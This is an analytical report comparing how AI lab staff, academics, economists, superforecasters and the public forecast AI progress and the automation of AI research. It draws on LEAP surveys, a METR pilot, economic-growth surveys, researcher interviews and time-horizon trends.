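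Experts and the public differed significantly on about nine in ten of the 68 LEAP forecasts, compared with 7.8% among expert groups. Sample size also affects this contrast, because the public sample had about 1,400 people, enough to detect very small differences. One of the significant results, for the low estimate of driverless taxi trips in 2027, had a delta of only 0.085. With two groups of 76, a difference of that size would have been significant about 15% of the time.

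The comparisons still make it unlikely that people in the AI industry as a whole expect much faster progress than computer scientists on the subjects LEAP asked about. If industry professionals had differed from computer scientists by a delta of 0.25 on every forecast, about 54 of the 68 comparisons between them should have been significant, but there were only 32 significant results across all six pairs of groups.

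A smaller gap would fit the results. If the other five pairs of groups had identical views, about 5% of their 340 comparisons, or 17, would have been significant by chance, leaving 15 significant results between industry professionals and computer scientists. That is 22% of that pair's 68 comparisons, about what a consistent delta of 0.11 would produce. This is close to the reading of the count most favorable to a gap, because it assigns every surplus result to that pair.

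A delta of 0.11 sounds negligible, but lab staff were only about a quarter of the industry group. Cliff's delta is an average over all possible pairs of people, so the industry group's delta is a weighted average of the deltas for its members. If the 56 people from outside the five leading companies had the same views as computer scientists, then

industry delta = (20 ÷ 76) × lab staff's delta ≈ 0.26 × lab staff's delta.

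An industry delta of 0.11 would then mean a delta of about 0.42 for lab staff, so a randomly chosen lab employee would give a higher forecast than a randomly chosen computer scientist about 71% of the time. That gap is bigger than the one between experts and superforecasters on driverless taxis. The industry delta would reach the 0.25 that LEAP could reliably detect only if lab staff's delta were 0.95, meaning that almost every lab employee gave a higher forecast than almost every computer scientist.

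The assumption about the other 56 people is extreme. Some of them also build large models, and if they lean towards lab staff's views, the implied gap for lab staff is smaller. The count is also compatible with no gap. But LEAP's finding of no systematic differences is good evidence only about the industry group as a whole.

The tests may also have understated lab staff's influence because they used unweighted answers. When Murphy and colleagues calculate LEAP's medians, they weight the answers to make the panel resemble the people they originally set out to survey. Employees of a broader set of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents to the first survey before weighting and 16% after, so they counted for about half as much in the tests as in the medians.

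### Questions closer to AI research

The Millennium Prize Problems question probably offers the best group comparison on a research task, because research in mathematics is much closer to automated AI research than taxis or electricity are. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that all categories of experts made largely similar forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040. But with 57 industry professionals on the panel, the groups could still differ moderately. Panellists also interpreted "substantially assist" in different ways, which could just as easily have hidden a gap as created one.

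LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* compares experts as a whole, superforecasters and the public, so it does not show whether lab staff and academics differed.

One question in that survey came fairly close to asking when AI could replace most of an organisation's staff. Panellists forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each have reported a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032. The median superforecaster said 2033, and the median member of the public said 2031. All three groups gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

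These dates are strikingly close, given that the groups have very different knowledge and incentives. Superforecasters mostly have no stake in AI companies, so the two groups might have been further apart if industry optimism strongly affected the experts' median. But most of LEAP's experts don't work in industry, so their median could stay the same even if lab staff gave much earlier dates.

People can also agree on a number for different reasons. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' market value per employee to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030. In their written explanations, some panellists attributed high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring. Only the second group was forecasting anything like automation. A lab employee and a professor could therefore both forecast $20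 million yet disagree about whether AI will take over research.

The question about junior hiring has the same problem. The median expert expected junior staff to make up 7.8% of large technology companies' new hires in 2040, and the median superforecaster expected 10%, but some panellists based their forecasts on AI and others on the wider economy.

In the spring 2026 survey that asked about AGI, experts and superforecasters again gave similar dates, 2050 and 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute also repeated the first survey's question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists gave probabilities for levels of a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

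The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 in about nine months. The definition didn't change, so it can't explain the convergence. More likely causes are news about AI and the published results of earlier surveys, which let panellists see what the other groups thought. The institute first released results in November 2025, after the surveys behind the 408 comparisons. If panellists in both groups have since moved their forecasts closer to everyone else's, LEAP's later surveys will show less disagreement than there is among similar people outside the panel.

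### Economists, industry and policy

A separate survey of AI's economic effects, from October 2025 to February 2026, offers a partial check on LEAP. Its researchers gave the same three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", a roughly even mix of industry and policy professionals.

In this survey too, the groups only roughly match lab staff and academics. Industry professionals could qualify by building frontier models or by making tools that use them. Economists needed a doctorate and a strong publication record or a post at a leading institution, but they didn't have to work at a university. The recruitment rules give an economist at a frontier AI company as an example of someone who qualifies.

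LEAP then gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. It reported computer scientists' answers separately, which makes the two surveys especially useful together. The table shows the median probability each group gave each scenario. The medians in a row don't have to add up to 100%, since each may come from a different person.

| Survey and group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half of answers for rapid |
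|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic effects: economists | 69 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7–20% |
| Economic effects: AI experts | 52 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5–20% |
| LEAP: economists | 54 | 25% | 50% | 20% | 10–30% |
| LEAP: AI experts | 126 | 20% | 55% | 23% | 12–30% |
| LEAP: computer scientists | 51 | 25% | 51% | 15% | 10–25% |

Forecasts differ much more within professions than between them. In the economic-effects survey, the median AI expert gave the rapid scenario a 15% probability and the median economist gave it 10%. But the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 5% to 20%, a range three times as wide as the gap between the medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave the scenario 5% or less, making them more sceptical than the median economist.

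Forecasts differed more between the two surveys than between the two professions. LEAP's economists gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice that given by economists in the other survey. AI experts also gave it a higher probability in LEAP, 23% against 15%. The researchers suggest that these gaps could be due to who was sampled or when they answered. LEAP's panellists all answered in February or early March, while some people in the other survey had answered as early as October. LEAP's economists had also joined a panel that is surveyed about AI every month. Such a panel may attract people who already take AI more seriously, or its members may come to do so by taking part.

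Comparing lab staff in one survey with academics in another can be misleading. Comparing the AI experts from LEAP with the economists from the economic-effects survey, for example, would give medians of 23% and 10%, a gap of 13 percentage points. Within either survey, the gap between the two groups was five points or less. Most of the 13 points would reflect who joined each survey and when they answered, even though the scenarios were the same.

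The closest comparison to lab staff and academics is between LEAP's AI experts and its computer scientists. The computer scientists gave the rapid scenario 15%, compared with 20% from the economists and 23% from the AI experts. People usually expect this pattern, in which academics who know the technology are more sceptical than people in and around the industry. The result also complicates the idea that economists are the sceptics, since they were closer to the AI experts than the computer scientists were.

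The eight-point difference may not come from industry. Policy researchers outnumbered industry professionals by 119 to 76 in LEAP's first three surveys, so they probably made up most of the 126 AI experts in February. If policy researchers gave the rapid scenario high probabilities, the combined median could be 23% even if industry professionals gave the same answers as computer scientists. It is just as possible that industry professionals gave higher probabilities than policy researchers, in which case the gap between industry and computer scientists is larger than eight points.

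A gap of eight percentage points could represent a difference of several years. As an illustration, suppose the deadline was the end of 2030, almost five years after the survey, and each group thought the rapid scenario had a constant yearly chance of arriving until it did. The computer scientists' 15% would then mean a chance of about 3.3% each year, and the AI experts' 23% a chance of about 5.3%. The cumulative chance would reach 50% in about 2047 for the computer scientists and 2039 for the AI experts.

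The gap would be eight years, with the computer scientists expecting to wait 1.6 times as long. These dates depend heavily on assuming that the yearly chance is constant. If both groups expected the chance to rise steeply in the 2030s, for example because AI had begun to speed up its own development, their medians would be earlier and closer together. Neither date is a forecast of when AI research will be automated, because the rapid scenario also requires capable robots.

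## What the groups dispute once a milestone is fixed

When forecasters assume that AI has reached a particular milestone, they seem to disagree less about whether AI progress will speed up, but just as much about what faster progress would do to the world. The clearest evidence is a 2025 pilot study in which one shared assumption nearly closed the gap between two groups, though neither group consisted of lab staff or academics. Field and colleagues interviewed lab staff and academics but didn't ask them for dates, so the interviews are better evidence of what the two groups argue about than of how many years apart their forecasts are.

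### Three questions inside one forecast

A prediction that automated research will speed up AI progress combines three judgments: when AI will reach some measurable level of ability, whether that ability is enough to do a researcher's whole job, and how much faster progress will become once AI does that job. Two people can therefore give the same low probability for completely different reasons.

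Conditional forecasts help to separate these doubts. Researchers ask people for the probability of an outcome, then ask again on the assumption that AI has reached a milestone. If the answers converge, people mainly disagreed about whether AI would reach it. If the answers still differ, people disagree about what the milestone means or what happens after it.

The table shows four invented forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI progress will triple in speed before 2029. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume they all think this can happen only if AI first learns to complete month-long research projects and then becomes able to replace human researchers.

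| Invented forecasts | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long projects | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| If so, AI can replace researchers | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| If so, progress triples in speed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Overall chance that progress triples | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance if AI completes the projects | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance if AI can replace researchers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

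Ben, Carla and Dev all start at 10%. Once everyone assumes that AI completes the projects, Ben agrees exactly with Ana, because he only doubted that AI would get that far. Carla agrees with them only once everyone assumes that AI can replace researchers. Dev disagrees even then, because he doubts that automating research would speed it up so much.

### A pilot study of faster AI progress

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put questions like these to eight experts on forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. One expert had a doctorate in computer science, another had a relevant master's degree, and three more had done research in machine learning. The experts are therefore a poor stand-in for lab staff, and the superforecasters are an even worse one for academics.

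The main question was whether effective compute would start growing three times as fast. METR compares two models by asking how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer one using only the algorithms of the older one's time, with about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice as much computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute has quadrupled. Growth counts as three times as fast if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

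This is a higher bar than it may sound, because growth compounds. Suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year for six years, or a millionfold in total. Fitting that growth into two years would require a thousandfold increase each year, not thirtyfold.

The definition still requires some judgement because no single benchmark can compare models of very different ability. Instead, a hypothetical panel of experts would decide when two models perform equally well, partly by considering their economic value. METR saw signs in participants' written explanations that some had interpreted the concepts differently.

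The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI does better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters, who behaved like Ben. A single forecaster with their median answers could have given AI at most a 44% chance of reaching the milestone (8 ÷ 18), because a higher chance would have pushed the overall forecast above 8%. The experts' tiny increase is harder to interpret, because they may already have been nearly certain that AI would reach the milestone, or they may have thought that reaching it would have little bearing on the pace of progress.

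Forecasts under another of the pilot's assumptions point to the second explanation. When the pilot's experts assumed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not. Someone who gives a threefold acceleration at least a 50% chance in that case, but only 20.5% if AI wins at month-long projects, must think such an AI has at most about a 41% chance of also being able to replace researchers (0.205 ÷ 0.50). This calculation is rough because it treats the group's medians as one person's beliefs, but it suggests that the experts saw a big difference between winning at month-long projects and automating research.

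Some superforecasters were much more sceptical than the experts about what would happen if AI could replace researchers. This matters for interpreting the pilot because replacing researchers is its closest milestone to automated AI research. The groups nearly agreed about the month-long projects, but possibly for different reasons. The experts may have doubted that the projects amounted to full automation, while some superforecasters doubted that full automation would lead to such rapid progress.

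Both groups thought an easier milestone, a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, would tell them little about acceleration. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks that take people about a day. Many participants already expected AI to achieve that score by 2027, so assuming it would happen did little to reveal what the groups disagree about. One participant also pointed out that the benchmark has few tasks and they don't change, so developers could train models to do well on it without making them much better at research in general.

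The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use halving or doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but they still disagreed.

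The experts and superforecasters raised their estimates by similar proportions, so their forecasts remained far apart. If one group doubles its forecast from 18% to 36% and another from 0.5% to 1%, the first forecast is still 36 times the second, and the gap grows from 17.5 to 35 percentage points. The written explanations suggest one reason for the disagreement. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided about whether the acceleration implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. The groups therefore still disagree partly about what AI could do, even when they assume the same rate of progress.

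These medians are imprecise. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so it can move noticeably if one person changes their mind, and METR warns that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The probabilities are also out of date. Both groups answered before the faster progress that Amodei and Cotra described in 2026, and would probably give a threefold acceleration a higher chance today.

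METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. A July 2025 workshop with participants from frontier AI companies, universities, government and civil society gives some reason to doubt this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The camps had different assumptions about how AI research works, so Toner and colleagues thought new data might not settle the argument.

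These findings conflict less than they seem to. The pilot's participants said how they would respond to a clear but imagined result. Someone who expects a plateau can accept a real result and still argue that the remaining work is the hard part. METR could find out which finding is right by questioning the same 18 people again once AI beats researchers at month-long projects.

### Economic growth if AI progress is rapid

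Economists and AI experts give very similar forecasts of economic growth, except when asked to assume that AI progress will be rapid. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked both groups for their overall forecasts of US growth and their forecasts under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

| Median forecast of annual growth | Economists | AI experts | Gap in percentage points |
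|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 2025–29, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 0.4 |
| 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| 2045–49, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 1.8 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts of economic growth for 2045–49 more than triples when they assume rapid progress, the opposite of what happened with the month-long projects in METR's pilot. Most of this disagreement doesn't show up in the overall forecasts because both groups think the rapid scenario is unlikely. A gap of 1.8 percentage points is large over the long run, since an economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years and one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13.

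The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them expected growth of 3.1% or less in 2045–49, which many economists would find reasonable, while another quarter expected 10% or more. The middle half of the economists' forecasts ranged only from 3.0% to 4.5%. The AI experts' higher median therefore reflects a large minority who expect extraordinary growth, rather than slightly greater optimism across the whole group.

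In their written explanations, economists mostly discussed how slowly economies absorb new technology. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures, and they expected shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars to hold growth back. An economist could hold these views and still agree with a lab researcher about when AI research will be automated.

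Karger and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the disagreement was about AI itself. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the growth forecasts, a standard measure of spread, into four parts. If *Y* is growth, *S* is the scenario and *I* is a forecaster picked at random, then

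V(*Y*) = E[V(*Y* | *S*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *S*, *I*] | *S*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *S*] | *I*)] + V(E[E[*Y* | *S*] | *I*]).

V means variance, E means average, and the vertical bar means "given". Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so *S* is either rapid or not rapid. The table explains the four parts in the order of the formula and gives their sizes for economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29.

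| Part of the variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is | 0.3% |

Only two of these parts measure disagreement between people, and together they make up 16.4% of the variance. Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress accounts for 0.3 of those 16.4 points, or about 2%, and disagreement about what AI would do to the economy accounts for the rest. Among the AI experts, the share from disagreement about rapid progress is about 3%. Karger and colleagues concluded that Cunningham was wrong and that people mostly disagree about the economic effects.

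Two invented forecasters illustrate the calculation. Maya gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and thinks it would mean 3% growth. Leo gives it a 20% chance and thinks it would mean 6% growth. Both expect 2% growth if progress isn't rapid, and neither is uncertain about growth within either scenario, so the first part of the variance is zero.

The average chance of rapid progress is 30%. Maya's forecast counts for twice as much as Leo's in the rapid scenario because she thinks it is twice as likely, so their combined growth forecast for that scenario is (2 × 3 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4%. The other three parts are then

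- disagreement about growth: 0.3 × [⅔ × (3 − 4)² + ⅓ × (6 − 4)²] = 0.60
- uncertainty about the scenario: (4 − 2)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.80
- disagreement about the chance of rapid progress: (4 − 2)² × 0.1² = 0.04.

The total is 1.44. Maya thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Leo does, but this difference accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.64 that comes from disagreement, about 6%.

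The last line of the example also shows a weakness in the method. The method measures disagreement about the chance of rapid progress as the variance of people's probabilities multiplied by *d*², where *d* is the difference in growth between the two scenarios. When *d* is small, the result is small however much people disagree about AI. The published shares imply that *d* was about one percentage point for the economists' 2025–29 forecasts. Even if half of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain it wouldn't happen, this part of the variance would have been only about 0.24, compared with 0.36 for disagreement about growth.

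Karger and colleagues' conclusion is sound for forecasts of economic growth but can't be extended to forecasts of when AI research will be automated. Most economists think that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly in the next few years, so their growth forecasts depend little on how capable they expect AI to become. Those expectations would explain far more of the differences between forecasts of when AI research will be automated.

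Karger and colleagues also note that two people who assume the rapid scenario may still imagine different AI systems, because the scenario bundles so many abilities. One may imagine AI that barely fits the description, while the other imagines AI that far exceeds it. The method would then count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, since participants who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

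LEAP's shorter version of the survey, from February 2026, suggests that academics can doubt that a scenario will happen without doubting its effects. Its computer scientists were the most doubtful about the rapid scenario, yet when they assumed it, their median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 5.0%, compared with 4.0% for AI experts and 3.0% for economists.

### The limits that lab researchers named

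Researchers at AI companies have also disagreed about how much automating research would speed up AI progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers removed uncertainty about timing by telling them to assume that AI had already taken over the work. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy had the employee's skills but thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much intellectual labour.

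The researchers thought AI progress might then be between 2 and 20 times as fast. If progress only doubled, even a fully automated company would miss METR's threefold threshold, but a twentyfold increase would easily pass it. People who agree about when AI will replace researchers could therefore still disagree widely about how much progress will accelerate.

Most of the five researchers said the main limit was the time and computing power needed for experiments. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments, so more ideas wouldn't help much. Small experiments need less computing power, but some methods work only in large models, and a company can't discover those without running large experiments. The researchers who expected bigger gains thought AI could choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and avoid the subtle mistakes that waste whole projects.

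The interviewees can't represent lab staff, because there were only five of them and the interviewers already knew them. Forethought says that their views probably resemble those of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their caution about computing power is more interesting for that reason, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All eight expected engineering work such as coding and debugging to drive automation over the next five years, but they disagreed about how quickly. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The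 other four were in between.

The disagreement was mostly about when AI would reach the milestone. Owen showed the eight participants some example tasks, such as changing part of a model and testing the result. Six said that AI able to complete such tasks alone would automate a substantial share of their working hours, but six doubted that AI would be able to complete them soon. The main obstacles they named were unreliability, weak planning on open-ended problems, shallow reasoning, difficulty using long documents, and a lack of new ideas.

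These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The research intern that OpenAI says it has built closely resembles what the two optimists expected by 2029. Engineering skill alone doesn't remove the remaining obstacles, such as choosing what to study and paying for experiments, which feature heavily in the interviews Field and colleagues carried out a year later.

### Interviews with lab staff and academics

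The study by Field and colleagues is the most direct evidence of what lab staff and academics dispute. They interviewed nine academics, seven current and four former employees of frontier companies, two researchers at large technology companies, two people at nonprofits and a startup founder.

The interviewers recruited participants in three ways. Seven had written papers on AI that automates research, or for or against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Eight came from relevant workshops at two major machine-learning conferences. The interviewers found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. This was a sensible way to find a range of opinions, but it favoured people who already had opinions, and the average machine-learning professor may never have thought about the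 subject. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics did.

The interviewers gave everyone the same definitions as the terms came up. They defined AI that automates research loosely, and an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. A wide range of outcomes falls between these definitions, including full automation of research without an explosion, for which the interviewers had no separate term. None of their 14 core questions asked for a date. The interviews therefore can't measure how far the groups disagree about timing, although participants often talked about it.

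Most participants expected AI to master programming first. A company researcher's reason was that a model that is excellent at coding is already close to being excellent at machine-learning research. Academics could accept that programming would come first without accepting the rest of the argument.

The groups mainly disagreed about whether steadily improving current methods would be enough to automate the rest. Academics more often thought that AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human researchers. Only seven participants worked at frontier companies, so at least five of those 12 did not. One of the five was probably the professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

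Sceptics most often doubted that AI could have important new ideas or recognise them. Two participants thought recognising them was the harder problem, since AI can already produce endless suggestions. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will change a discipline, so developers have little data for training a model to pick them. Field describes this as an argument about whether such ideas differ in degree or in kind from what AI already produces. An exact milestone won't settle it, because a sceptic can accept that AI has passed the milestone but still deny that it has had a truly original idea.

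The second big dispute was about what happens after AI starts to improve itself. Field thinks the dispute over "recursive self-improvement" is about the "recursive" part, meaning whether each improvement makes the next one easier, so that progress accelerates uncontrollably. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself at all, but 16 were sceptical at some point about an explosive feedback loop. At least seven of those 16 came from outside universities. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, as it had in Forethought's interviews with company researchers. Academics were not alone in doubting an explosion, even if they expressed more of the doubts.

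Two participants' forecasts illustrate how much an exact milestone can reduce the disagreement. The doctoral student who doubted that current language models could produce field-changing ideas still expected that within one or two years, by the autumn of 2027, AI would find much more efficient ways of pre-training models, the first and usually most expensive stage of building them. A company researcher estimated that AI's time horizon would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings of four months each, which would be in the spring of 2027. The sceptical student expected a real contribution to AI research about as early as the company researcher expected AI to complete a week-long task, although the milestones are different and two people prove very little.

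The evidence for the split is fairly weak. Field developed the categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts that compare the groups, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read the transcripts one at a time and either assign each participant a position or say it was unsure.

With such small groups, a single classification can change the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six of the seven lab staff and three of the nine academics saw a clear path. If the groups didn't really differ, chance would produce a split at least that extreme about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. If Claude had classified one of those six lab staff differently, the figure would rise to about 31%. The interviews are good evidence that some lab staff and academics hold these views,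 but much weaker evidence of how common each view is in either group.

### Why the interviewees thought they disagreed

Participants suggested several explanations for the split, which the interviews had no way to test.

- People who believe in rapid progress leave universities to join AI companies. Researchers at the companies described "deep believers" making this move, and Field adds that high salaries and large research budgets attract people too.
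- Lab staff have watched progress from close up. One former company researcher said that people inside the labs remember what models were like two and four years earlier, along with the sceptical arguments of the time that turned out to be wrong.
- Academic culture rewards criticism. One professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it, and a doctoral student said that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Decades of failed promises about AI have strengthened this habit.
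- Companies encourage their staff to discuss self-improving AI. All of the lab staff reported regular conversations about it at work, and one said that leaders brought it up themselves. Many academics had given it little thought.
- Companies need investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The more sceptical participants made this point.

The explanations could all be partly true, and some would be hard to tell apart. At least three would fit a researcher who joins a company because they expect rapid progress, then sees rapid progress there and talks about it every week. Participants were also explaining other people's views as well as their own, and it is easier to believe that culture or money shapes the other side's views than one's own.

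Where participants live may also affect their views. A professor in China said that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared more about useful products. Several participants described similar scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and Britain. The published list of participants gives each person's type of employer but not their country. If more of the academics than the lab staff lived far from Silicon Valley, location could explain some of the apparent split between companies and universities.

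## How much private information could explain

Private information could explain why lab staff give dates several months earlier than academics, or perhaps a few years earlier if it also leads them to think AI is improving faster. It is unlikely to explain a gap of a decade. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees attributed lab staff's expectations to their having watched progress from the inside, but by December 2026 outsiders could see or estimate much of what the companies knew.

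"Private information" here means what a frontier company knows and outsiders don't: how well its unreleased models perform, how much faster its staff work with AI, how its training runs are going, and what research it plans next. Lab leaders' public statements don't count, because academics can read them too.

If private information causes the gap, lab staff should have the biggest advantage over outsiders on questions about the next year or two. Someone who has already used a model due out next spring has a big advantage in predicting that spring's test scores, but hardly any in predicting what AI will do in 2045. When a company publishes its data, outsiders' forecasts should also move towards those of lab staff, while lab staff's forecasts should barely change because they already knew the data.

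### How long the head start lasts

The delay between a discovery inside a company and its publication varies a lot. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, on 23 September and posted them nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders read that judgement 16 weeks after 15 July.

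An unreleased model may also be only slightly better than the public one. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user compared two internal Anthropic models with public models from the same dates and found differences equal to about three weeks of progress. The best unreleased model could be further ahead, and OpenAI's training results stayed private for longer, so six months is a reasonable figure for estimating the effect of a head start.

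### What six months is worth

Time horizons give a rough answer. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, going from a horizon of *H* to a horizon of *H\** takes

*d* × log₂(*H\** ÷ *H*) months.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but a later update cut this to about 3.5 months for recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months and reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in November. The starting horizon is harder to determine because METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to a warning added in May 2026 to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The table therefore starts from 16 hours, though the best models may already have passed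 that.

| Length of task | Doublings needed from 16 hours | Time if horizons double every 4 months | Time if they double every 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months | 10 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months | 21 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months | 31 months |

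Someone who sees a model six months before outsiders do, and who agrees with them about the doubling time, will predict automation at most six months earlier than they do. The difference disappears if the outsiders allow for companies' unreleased models.

Public data from the past year show that a newer model changes the projected date little when the trend holds. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach a working month around the end of August 2027. Starting instead from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 gives late June 2027, so nine months of new models moved the date by about two months.

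Uncertainty about the measurements matters about as much as a head start. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the faster rate.

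The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that this assumption fails for short tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. The relationship between length and difficulty is steadier for longer tasks, but nobody has tested it on tasks that take years.

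### When private information changes the rate

Lab staff could expect automation years earlier than academics do if their companies' data showed that AI was improving much faster than outsiders believed. The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the company shared internal data between August and October. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

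This surprised some well-informed outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Many people then predicted earlier dates, as we would expect if private information explained the disagreement. But most of them follow AI progress closely, and nobody has measured whether machine-learning academics have done the same.

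Much of the acceleration was already visible in public data. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 times, and adding the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. If an academic thinks that automating AI research would take another ten years at the old pace, the published estimate would shorten that to 5.9 years, and including the unreleased models would shorten it to 5.3, about seven months less. This assumes that the faster pace lasts and that benchmark scores track research ability, and sceptics could reasonably question both.

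The internal models may matter more for what they show about the shape of the trend. Their results make it much less likely that Anthropic's Mythos models were a single jump after which progress returned to its usual pace, a possibility that the public models alone can't rule out. It is still unclear how much faster progress has become, because METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

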